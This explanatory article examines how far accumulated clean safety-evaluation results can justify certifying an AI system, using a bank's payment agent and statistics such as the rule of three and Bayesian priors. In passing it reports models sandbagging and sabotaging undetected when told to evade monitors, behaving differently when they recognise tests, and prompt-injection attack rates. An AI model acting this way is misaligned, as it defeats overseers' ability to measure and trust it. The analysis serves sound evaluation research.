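# Certifying an AI system as safe from accumulated passing evaluations

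## What it means to certify an AI system from test results

Certifying an AI system means deciding, on stated evidence, that a specific system is safe enough for a specific use. A developer, an auditor or a public authority may make the decision. Much of the evidence usually comes from safety evaluations, which are defined procedures that test for one or more kinds of unsafe behaviour. Each evaluation consists of trials, and a trial may be a single prompt, a whole session with a user, or a campaign in which hired attackers (red teamers) try to make the system misbehave. If testers see no failure in any trial, the result is clean. Researchers in statistics and software reliability have long asked whether many clean results justify calling a system safe, and AI developers now face the same question with every major release.

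Suppose, for example, that a bank wants an AI agent to serve its customers. The agent reads messages, looks up accounts and can move money, but it must never make an unauthorised transfer, meaning one the account holder did not approve. The bank's testers have run it through 3,000 simulated sessions, some routine and some containing forged requests or instructions hidden in a payment reference, and saw no unauthorised transfers. In service, the agent will handle about 10 million sessions a year, or roughly 3,300 for each session tested.

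### Four claims from one record

Suppose the testers continue to 10,000 sessions, still without a failure. People might use that record to support at least four claims, which differ a good deal in what it takes to justify them.

The most modest claim is that no failure was seen. It covers only past tests, so it requires little more than accurate records. It also depends on the checking software, because an unauthorised transfer that the software missed would not appear in the record as a failure.

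A system passes when its record meets a pass mark that somebody chose. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, lists interpreting the results as a separate step in evaluation design, after deciding what to measure and how. The pass mark can be below 100%. Common Sense Media, which rates AI products for the risk they pose to children, sets a minimum of 95% for detecting clear disclosures of a crisis, so a product could miss 500 such disclosures in 10,000 and still meet it. A pass mark can also set how much testing is required. A bank that demanded 30,000 clean sessions could not pass its agent on 10,000.

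A third claim is that the system will behave safely in use. This is the claim a certificate makes, and it is a prediction about sessions that haven't been run, with customers whose messages aren't scripted. Safety in use is a matter of degree, so the prediction needs a rate of harmful behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a finding close to the bank's concern. In realistic browsing and office settings, the company found Astra significantly less likely than its predecessor to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions. That comparison is useful to a bank choosing between the two models, but the overview gives no rate, so the bank cannot work out how many of 10 million sessions would go wrong.

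The strongest claim is that the system cannot fail. No number of trials can establish this, because the system could still fail in the next session after 10,000 without a failure. Establishing it would take a proof about how the system works, and *Affirmative safety* (2024), a proposal to make developers of high-risk AI show that they keep risks below set limits, found few such formal guarantees for the most advanced systems. The bank can instead withhold the credentials that a transfer requires, but the assurance then depends mostly on the design of the payment system rather than on the 10,000 sessions.

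### What a certificate has to name

A prediction about use is too vague to check until its author specifies what it covers. The author can specify most of this in six entries, which might read as follows for the bank's agent.

| Entry | The bank's agent (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| System version | The model snapshot, its standing instructions, its tools, its filters and any back-up model |
| Use | Customer-service sessions on personal accounts |
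| Operating conditions | Text chat only, a ceiling on each transfer, fraud monitoring switched on |
| Unsafe event | Money leaves an account without the account holder's approval |
| Accepted failure rate | At most 1 in 10 million sessions, or about one a year |
| Period of validity | Twelve months, or until any other entry changes |

The version being certified can be hard to identify. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two products with identical model weights (the numbers that training produces) but different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for their successors. Filters can also change which model answers a request. In one test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that Fable 5.1 encountered during coding tasks. A cybersecurity filter diverted most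 of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which served 95% of those that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 served and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The figure published for Fable 5.1 therefore mostly measured Opus 4.8, though it fairly reflected what a customer would have encountered.

Operating conditions can matter as much as the model. Anthropic also tested Fable 5.1 as a browsing agent in 110 environments that contained hidden attacks, with ten attempts in each. No attack succeeded with the company's strongest safeguards on, but 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded with the safeguards off. A certificate that didn't mention the safeguards would not distinguish between these two situations.

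A system's uses also change. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on it. A week earlier, the company had noted in the same document that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and had added Astra's results on the new versions. The model's uses and the tests behind its safety claims had both changed within a month of release, which is a practical reason to give a certificate a period of validity.

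Defining the unsafe event and the accepted rate is a matter of policy, and testing cannot supply either. In the discussion under the essay *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, one commenter imagines the same metal rod in two worlds, one with a safety standard for car parts that the rod meets and one without the standard. The commenter grants that the car would be equally safe in both, but says that using the rod would not be equally wise. Older industries put numbers on such standards. *Affirmative safety* cites the nuclear industry, where reactor designers must show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. As an illustration, it suggests that AI regulators might accept a 1 in 100,000 risk of a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that AI companies' published safety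 frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds. The bank's own rule, "never", is a sensible instruction to give an engineer, but a certificate based on trials still needs a numerical rate.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Capability tests measure what a system can do when someone tries hard to get it done, while propensity tests measure what it tends to do in the course of its work. Anthropic ran both kinds on Mythos 5.1. Its biological and chemical tests assessed, among other things, whether the model could stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists in weapons development. For some of these tests, the company used an earlier "helpful-only" snapshot without harmlessness safeguards, because refusals would have made the model look less capable than it was. Its alignment tests scored the model's behavior in simulated situations, for example whether it deceived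 users or ignored explicit constraints.

The same model can do badly on tests that instruct it to evade monitoring and well on tests without such instructions, because the two measure different things. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI also found that, without such instructions, the model was less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions.

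Clean results also mean different things for capability and propensity. A model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can, but one that does not complete it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right prompt or tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capabilities but not upper bounds. A clean propensity result describes behaviour only in the situations the testers chose. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should report results both with and without safeguards, partly because a model that looks safe may only lack ability, in which case the results do not show whether its safeguards work.

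The bank's 3,000 sessions were a propensity test. In a capability test, the bank would order the agent to move money without approval and see whether it could get past the payment controls. If determined attempts fail, the agent's tendencies matter less. If they succeed, the bank is relying on the agent's tendency not to try, and the certificate can be no stronger than the evidence about that tendency.

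### Odds, likelihood ratios and independence

Some vocabulary from probability makes it possible to say how much a clean result proves. The prior odds are the odds that the system is unsafe before anyone takes the test results into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio connects them. It is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe:

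posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 means that the result was equally probable whether the system is safe or unsafe, so it is not evidence for either. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more strongly the result favours safety.

Suppose the bank's agent either is so reliable that 3,000 clean sessions were practically certain, or has a fault that makes it carry out an unauthorised transfer once in every 1,000 sessions on average. An agent with the fault gets through one session cleanly with probability 0.999, and through 3,000 with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.05. The likelihood ratio is 0.05 divided by 1, or 1/20. If the bank's engineers began with odds of 1 to 4 that the agent had the fault (a probability of 20%), the clean record lowers the odds to 1 to 80, a probability of about 1.2%.

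That is good evidence against a fault of that size. Now suppose the fault appears once in a million sessions, which would still mean ten unauthorised transfers a year. An agent with this fault would get through 3,000 sessions cleanly with probability 0.997, so the same clean record gives a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1 and the odds stay close to 1 to 4. Statisticians often summarise a clean record with a confidence bound, the highest failure rate that the observed results do not rule out at a stated error level.

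The multiplication is valid only if the sessions are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probability of failure in another. Test sessions often aren't independent, because testers produce many of them from a few scripts. In Anthropic's browsing test, all 29 successful attacks on the unprotected model fell within 10 of the 110 environments. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the 29 successes would have been spread over about 26 environments. Evidently some environments were much easier to attack than others, so ten attempts in one environment gave less information than one attempt in each of ten. If the bank's testers made their 3,000 sessions by rewording 50 scripts, the figure of 1/20 overstates what they learned.

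### Who relies on passing evaluations

Developers most visibly certify AI systems from test results in the system cards they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes its evaluations and rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", a judgement supported by a longer risk report. The LessWrong post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* disputes such reasoning for evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

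Outside evaluators supply part of the evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes three forms of this work: independent evaluations, reviews of the company's methods, and probing by subject experts. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that some evaluators had days where they once had weeks, and that researchers often share a single rate-limited connection to the model, which rules out large evaluations before release. California and dozens of countries nonetheless want mandatory AI audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), which describes the auditors' profession as working on behalf of the companies that build the systems.

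### From "it passed" to "it is safe"

The bank has run 3,000 test sessions without a failure and wants a year without an unauthorised transfer. It first has to work out what the absence of failures implies about the failure rate in sessions like the ones it tested. Then it has to decide how much that finding should change its opinion of the agent, which depends on what its engineers had reason to believe beforehand and on how the agent came to pass. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that a developer who runs the same tests on many snapshots during training, and uses the results to steer the training, will end up with a model that is bound to pass. The pass is then much weaker evidence that the model is sound. The bank also has to decide how many sessions to require and when its testers may stop, preferably before anyone sees a result.

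Besides making unauthorised transfers, the agent might leak account details or help a fraudster, and the bank will have a separate evaluation for each danger. It needs an argument, which safety engineers call a safety case, to combine the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out such an argument about misalignment in eight main claims. One is "Threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has thought of the dangers that matter. The bank would have to make the same claim about its own list of dangers, and passing the evaluations does not show that the list is complete.

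The bank must also assume that the agent will treat real customers as it treated simulated ones, but some models can tell the two apart. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2 linked the model's internal recognition of being in a test to a concrete choice or action in 43% of audit transcripts. The post complains that the company gives little idea of how this recognition changed the model's behaviour. A new model version, a new kind of fraud or a single bad transfer in the second month could also undo the bank's conclusion, so the bank needs to know in advance what would make it suspend or withdraw the certificate, and what the law would require of it then.

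## What a run of clean results proves about the failure rate

The bank's 3,000 clean sessions rule out some failure rates and leave others open. To find where the line falls, suppose that every session has the same probability p of ending in an unauthorised transfer, whatever happens in the other sessions. The agent gets through one session cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n sessions with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the luckier the agent must have been. Statisticians usually draw the line at the rate where a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

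(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if an agent completes n sessions without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. For 3,000 sessions the bound is 0.1%, or one failure in 1,000 sessions (the exact value is 0.0998%). An agent that failed at that rate would make 10,000 unauthorised transfers in a year of 10 million sessions, whereas the bank's certificate allows about one.

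The bound falls only in proportion to the number of clean sessions. After 10,000 clean sessions, the record would still be consistent with 3,000 bad transfers a year. To bring the bound down to 1 in 10 million, the bank would need 30 million clean sessions, which is three years of the agent's expected traffic. The Clopper–Pearson method extends the same calculation to records that contain failures. For one failure in n sessions, it gives a bound of about 4.7/n, so a single bad transfer would raise the requirement to about 47 million sessions.

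### What 95% confidence does not mean

Over many uses, the method gives a bound at or above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 sessions. Kalra and Paddock explain in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report on self-driving cars, that the bound is random only until the data come in, after which the true rate either lies below it or does not.

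Suppose 1,000 vendors each offered the bank an agent, and every agent failed slightly more often than once in 1,000 sessions. Nearly 50 of them would still get through 3,000 sessions without a failure. The bank could report the same 95% bound for each of the 50, and the bound would be wrong every time. To estimate the probability that an agent with a clean record is a good one, the bank also has to know something about the agents it is given to test.

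The figure of 10,000 bad transfers is the highest consistent with the record at this error level, not a forecast. The true number could be zero. The error level is a convention. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes uses 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level, the same 3,000 sessions give a bound of 0.023%, less than a quarter as high.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the classical reading of a confidence statement "rather contrived". They preferred to calculate how likely the system is to keep working, which requires a prior belief about its failure rate. If an observer starts with no view of that rate, the probability of surviving a further time t after a time t₀ without a failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). A clean record therefore gives even odds of another clean stretch of the same length.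 The same formula works for sessions instead of hours. After 3,000 clean sessions, the bank has an even chance that the next 3,000 will be clean, and about a 0.03% chance of a clean year. It would need 10 million clean sessions for even odds on the year.

Someone who starts with good reason to trust the system can conclude more, but most of the confidence comes from that reason. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer who wants to show a median time to failure of a million hours with only 1,000 hours of testing essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. A good track record rarely justifies so strong a belief. If a development method has succeeded in all of n projects, an observer who began with no view should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next project won't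 succeed.

### How much testing a rare failure needs

Aviation engineers faced these numbers decades before AI developers did. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive.

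*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test flight software against a similar standard, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this standard runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A reliable estimate needs more than one failure, so a proper test would take even longer.

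Kalra and Paddock did the same for cars. In 2013, American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a developer would have to drive self-driving cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars do no worse on injuries, but would be almost no evidence about deaths.

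Testers usually repair the fault behind each failure and carry on, but reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing record of a command and control system repaired in this way. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the faults that often cause failures early, and the ones that remain rarely cause them. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

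Butler and Finelli extrapolated the repair records of six programs until each program would meet the flight standard. The last fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. A repair also produces a different system. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certified Control* that changing a self-driving car's code invalidates the statistical evidence from its earlier miles. By the same reasoning, a bank that rewrites its agent's standing instructions after session 2,999 should restart its count from zero.

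Adding safeguards could also reduce the testing needed, but only if their errors are independent. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every action, and each is wrong once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about three times in a trillion runs. However, Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than independence predicts. Without independence, engineers have to measure the rate of shared errors directly, which takes as much testing as before.

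The bank has one advantage over an aircraft maker. Butler and Finelli accept that testing becomes feasible for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a test takes a tenth of a second per input, their flight standard needs over a million years of testing for a system that receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that receives an input a month. The bank's agent handles a session about every three seconds, and the bank can simulate many sessions at once. If a simulated session cost 10 cents, 30 million would cost $3 million, which is expensive but possible. It would be harder to produce 30 million sessions that are independent of one another and resemble what customers will send.

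### How far a clean result can move the odds

A confidence bound doesn't measure how strongly a clean record favours a safe agent over an unsafe one. The likelihood ratio does. The ratio of 1/20 for the bank's 3,000 sessions came from comparing an agent that fails once in 1,000 sessions with one that practically never fails. Real choices are seldom so stark. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares an unsafe rate, pᵤ, with an acceptable rate, pₛ, that is lower but not zero. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then

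[(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

Kaur usually sets the acceptable failure rate at half the unsafe rate, because safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction in harm. For the bank, comparing one failure in 1,000 sessions with one in 2,000 gives a ratio of about 0.22, which is much weaker evidence than 1/20.

Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of an evaluation as the largest factor by which a single result can move the odds within a given testing budget. The ceiling has one value for evidence of safety and another for evidence of danger. For a fixed set of prompts, a clean result is the best possible evidence of safety, so it sets the ceiling for safety. Kaur measures the ceiling in bits, where one bit halves or doubles the odds, so the bank's ratio of 0.22 is about 2.2 bits. Testers cannot raise the ceiling by rescoring or combining the same answers, because processing a result adds no information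 about the system that produced it.

Two theorems follow. Let N be the largest number of independent trials that anyone could feasibly run, τ the likelihood ratio that the certifier requires (which can be set from the costs of the two possible mistakes), and r the acceptable rate divided by the unsafe rate. The boundary lies at an unsafe rate of about

−ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

The first theorem covers unsafe rates above the boundary, where a feasible number of clean trials can provide the required evidence. At an unsafe rate of 1%, for example, 138 clean prompts halve the odds that the system is unsafe, and 458 cut them to a tenth. The second theorem covers rates below the boundary, where no feasible evaluation of this kind can provide that evidence, however varied its prompts. If testers can run at most 100,000 trials and want only to halve the odds, the boundary is about 1 failure in 72,000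 trials. At the bank's limit of 1 in 10 million, halving the odds would take about 14 million clean sessions.

The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and comes from a result on "zero numerators" that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in a medical journal in 1983. The "impossibility" in the second theorem's title depends heavily on the choice of N. A developer who can run 14 million useful automated sessions faces a different boundary from one who can run 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger lies below the boundary, because nobody has good figures for how often models give real help with, for instance, biological weapons.

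The boundary also depends on what testers count as a failure. The bank could count every session in which the agent starts to prepare an unauthorised transfer, even if the payment system blocks the transfer. Preparations would be more common than completed transfers, so finding none would be more informative. The bank would then need separate evidence of how often a preparation leads to a completed transfer.

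Kaur grants that the boundary would move if adaptive testing could find rare failures with fewer trials than the theorems assume. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from the assurance company DNV, describes a method intended to do this for vehicles and robots. Testers first use early test results to fit a statistical model that predicts which scenarios are likely to cause failures. They then draw many of their scenarios from that group and the rest from normal operation, and weight each result by how common its scenario is in real use. In simulations of a car's cruise control and a small drone, this gave tighter bounds than ordinary sampling.

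The bank could try something similar. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 real sessions contains a forged instruction, and that the agent makes unauthorised transfers only in those sessions. If the bank ran 10,000 sessions with forged instructions and saw no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in 10,000 for such sessions and 3 in 100 million overall. That would meet the certificate's limit with one three-thousandth of the testing. But if the agent can also fail in ordinary sessions, the bank would still need to test those and apply the rule of three to them.

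### What eight test suites can certify

Kaur calls (1 − p)ⁿ the false-certification probability, since it is the chance that a system with an unsafe failure rate p gets through n trials cleanly. It is not the share of certified systems that are unsafe. Kaur calculates it for a range of rates and test sizes:

| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
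|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The first three columns span the sizes of the eight public test suites that Kaur audited, from XSTest, with 250 prompts, to a version of SafetyBench with 2,100 questions. AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, would almost always expose a model that fails once in 100 prompts, but a model that fails once in 1,000 would pass every prompt 59% of the time. To keep the chance of a clean result below 5%, a suite needs 299 prompts for a model that fails once in 100, which seven of the eight suites have, and 2,995 for one that fails once in 1,000, which none has.

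Comparing two models is harder than certifying one. Kaur simulated how often each of the eight suites would detect an improvement if an old model failed on 1% of prompts and a new one on 0.5%. AdvBench would detect it 22.6% of the time, and SafetyBench, the best of the eight, 59.3%. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 3,700 prompts per model. A developer can therefore have good evidence that a model fails on fewer than 1% of prompts without having good evidence that it is safer than the last one.

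Kaur's audit calculates from the sizes of these suites and assumed failure rates, and does not measure how any model behaves on them. The suites also test different things. XSTest uses 250 harmless prompts to check whether a model refuses too much, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Kaur puts them on one scale because developers cite all of them to support the same sort of claim, and lists this simplification among the paper's limitations. The exact percentages depend on the assumed rates, and there is little published evidence for those. But across the plausible range, the suites are large enough to catch failures that occur 1 time in 100 and far too small to catch those that occur 1 time in 10,000.

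Developers could report their results better with little effort. In a preliminary review of nine model reports from leading AI companies, Kaur found only one harm rate given with exact numbers of both failures and trials. Even exact numbers can mislead if the unit is unclear. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts (exact 95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so a reader cannot work out how often a user would receive a harmful answer.

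### One failure against a clean record

Kaur shows that a clean record can tell us more than one observed failure, depending on how common the failure would be in an unsafe system. With the acceptable rate again at half the unsafe rate, the two results are equally strong evidence when the unsafe rate is about 0.69/n. That is 1 in 750 for 520 prompts and about 1 in 4,300 for the bank's 3,000 sessions.

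The crossing point is the unsafe rate at which a clean record and a single failure carry equal evidence. Below it, a clean record loses its value as evidence, while a single failure keeps most of its value. At an unsafe rate of 1 in 100,000, one failure in 520 prompts nearly doubles the odds that the system is unsafe and carries 266 times as much evidence, in bits, as a clean run of 520. Above the crossing point, the clean record is stronger evidence. At an unsafe rate of 1%, it carries 3.8 bits, compared with 2.8 for a single failure.

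Those 2.8 bits favour the safer system, even though the run included a failure. A model that fails on 1% of prompts should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, and one that fails half as often should produce two or three, so one failure fits the second model better. A single failure favours the safer system whenever the unsafe rate is more than twice the crossing rate.

The bank could easily misuse this result. If its engineers compare a failure rate of one in 1,000 sessions with one in 2,000, a single bad transfer in 3,000 sessions favours the lower rate by a factor of about 2.2. But at that rate the agent would still make 5,000 unauthorised transfers a year. An agent that met the certificate's limit would have only about a 1 in 3,300 chance of making any bad transfer in 3,000 sessions, so one bad transfer is strong evidence that the agent does not meet it.

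Testers may also want to know whether a system can produce a dangerous output at all. If they reproduce such an output and their method has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the finding multiplies the odds that the system has the capability by about 100. When the output is rare, a clean record hardly changes those odds, because a capable system would probably have a clean record too.

### Whether the test would have caught an unsafe system

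So far, the evidence in each trial has come from the failure rate, as if that were a property of the system alone. It also depends on how hard the testers try. Kaur therefore rewrites the likelihood ratio in terms of two catch rates. The first, q₁, is the probability that one run of the test produces a failure if the system is unsafe, and q₀ is the same probability if the system is acceptable. A clean result in n independent runs has a likelihood ratio of

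[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Suppose that a skilled red team makes an unsafe agent fail in 90% of its campaigns and an acceptable one in 10%. A clean campaign is then one-ninth as likely with an unsafe agent as with an acceptable one, a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9. If testers instead used a fixed set of prompts that an unsafe agent fails once in 1,000 times and an acceptable one once in 2,000, they would need about 4,400 clean results for equally strong evidence. The red team's evidence is much weaker if it also makes acceptable agents fail in 85% of campaigns, because even five clean campaigns then count for less than one did before. If the rate is 90% for both, a clean campaign gives no evidence about which kind of agent was tested. Readers therefore need to know how often the red team's attacks succeed against acceptable agents as well as unsafe ones.

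These gains depend on counting trials correctly. An attacker who sends 100 messages, each adapted to the last reply, has completed one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different attacker or a fresh random seed, and with no memory of the first trial. Counting each message as a separate trial would inflate the evidence a hundredfold, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the framework in their own favour.

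The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo calls a test of a claim severe if it would very probably have exposed the claim as false, had it been false. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, draws on Mayo and Karl Popper to argue that researchers should treat safety claims as conjectures that have to survive such tests. An agent that fails once in 1,000 sessions would have had a 95% chance of failing at least once in the bank's 3,000 sessions, so they severely test the claim that the agent fails less often than that. They barely test the claim in the certificate, because even an agent that fails once in 10 million sessions would have had only about a 0.03% chance of failing during them.

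Navaie is wary of numerical targets like aviation's one in a billion, because research on keeping advanced AI under control lacks stable conditions, well-defined failures and records of how often they occur. That is a fair objection to putting a number on the claim that "the model will not deceive its overseers", but it is weaker for the bank, whose unsafe event is recorded in a ledger.

A single pass can be very weak evidence of safety even when the failure is fairly common. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) examined irreversible damage by AI agents on 20 tasks. The smallest model caused damage on seven tasks and the most capable on only one, but a single audit of that task missed the damage 84% of the time. If audits were independent, it would take 18 to bring the chance that all of them miss the damage below 5%.

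Claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability often rest on too few trials. In their 2026 ICML paper *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat such a claim as a statistical test of whether the model's success rate is below a stated threshold. They applied the test to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials for the thresholds implied by their policy claims. For example, 100 failed attempts cannot support a claim that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3%. The UK's AI Security Institute wants evaluators to explain why their evidence is sufficient, for instance by showing that they guarded against weak prompting and deliberate underperformance by the model.

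The most direct way to show that a test could have caught an unsafe system is to run it on a system known to be unsafe, called a positive control. The bank could make a copy of its agent that obeys payment instructions hidden in messages, and have several red teams attack it without telling them what is wrong. If they make it fail in all of 20 independent campaigns, the calculation used for clean sessions shows, with 95% confidence, that they would miss this fault at most 14% of the time, a catch rate of at least 86%. Kaur observes that AI companies routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never publish the catch rate.

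That figure would hold only for faults like the planted one. A red team that always finds an agent obeying hidden instructions might never find one that misreads joint accounts. The figure would also be too high if the real agent, unlike the control, behaved better when it recognised a test. The other catch rate, q₀, is harder to measure because the bank would need an agent it already knew to be acceptable. Kaur advises using the highest plausible value of q₀, which makes the clean result count for less. With q₁ at 86% and q₀ at no more than 10%, one clean campaign against the real agent would cut the odds of a fault like the planted one by a factor of at least six.

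## How prior evidence changes what clean results prove

A clean red-team campaign might cut the odds of a fault by a factor of six, but the bank can only act on that if it knows what the odds were before the campaign. If a fault is common, enough testing soon outweighs the starting odds. But 3,000 clean sessions barely change the odds of a fault as rare as the certificate's limit of 1 in 10 million sessions, so the bank's conclusion about such a fault depends almost entirely on the starting odds.

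A certifier who needs to show such a low failure rate must therefore rely on other evidence too, such as the design of the payment controls, an inspection of the code or the record of earlier systems. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine such evidence with test results. The certifier expresses the evidence as a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and then updates that distribution using the test results.

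### Why a full prior is hard to defend

The bank's engineers would have to assign a probability to every range of failure rates, such as between 1 in a million and 1 in 2 million. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that experts in critical software can do this well. Weather forecasters and bookmakers judge probabilities accurately because they make predictions daily and soon see the outcome. Software experts work on comparatively few products and seldom learn the true failure rate of a reliable one.

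Analysts often get round this by choosing a mathematically convenient curve. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that such a curve adds unjustified assumptions, and that with few or no failures the conclusion depends heavily on them. Even the two priors that statisticians commonly use to express ignorance give different results for the same agent. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, the bank would need about 30 million clean sessions to be 95% confident that its agent meets the limit. With the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near zero, it would need about 19 million.

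A prior that looks pessimistic before testing can lead to optimistic conclusions afterwards, as Strigini and Povyakalo point out. For example, if engineers assume, to be cautious, that a faulty agent would fail in every session, then a single clean session would prove the agent faultless.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a partial belief that they can defend, rather than a full prior. The assessor then calculates which of the priors that fit this belief leads to the least favourable conclusion. If the system passes under that prior, it passes under all the others that fit. One of the roots of this method is *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), which began from "the inevitability of uncertainty" about safety claims.

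Suppose the bank wants 99% confidence that the agent fails in at most 1 in 1,000 sessions. Its engineers are 90% confident that the agent is free of the fault and so has a failure rate of exactly zero, but they have no view on how to spread the other 10% across the other possible rates. The calculation assumes the worst case, which puts all of that 10% on a rate just above 1 in 1,000, where the claim is false and the fault is as hard as possible to detect. At a lower rate the claim would still be true, and a much higher rate would probably have caused failures in testing.

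The least favourable prior thus has just two points, with 90% of the probability at zero and 10% just above 0.001. A fault-free agent always gets through n sessions cleanly, and the faulty one does so with probability 0.999ⁿ. Writing θ for the starting confidence and p for the claimed limit, Bayes' theorem gives

confidence after n clean sessions = θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The same calculation is easier to follow in odds. The engineers start at odds of 1 to 9 that the agent is faulty, and to be 99% confident that it isn't, they have to reach 1 to 99, a reduction by a factor of 11. Each clean session multiplies the odds by 0.999, so they need 2,397 clean sessions. Engineers who start with a 50% probability that the agent is faulty have to cut the odds by a factor of 99, which takes 4,593 sessions.

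| Starting confidence that the agent is fault-free | Clean sessions for 99% confidence in at most 1 in 1,000 | Clean sessions for 95% confidence in at most 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6,789 | 51.4 million |
| 50% | 4,593 | 29.4 million |
| 90% | 2,397 | 7.5 million |

For the same two targets, the classical method needs 4,603 and 30 million clean sessions, though "confidence" means something different in that method. Engineers who start out 50% confident that the system meets its target need almost as many sessions as the classical method requires, and those who start at 10% need more. Starting at 90% saves the bank three-quarters of the sessions needed for its certificate.

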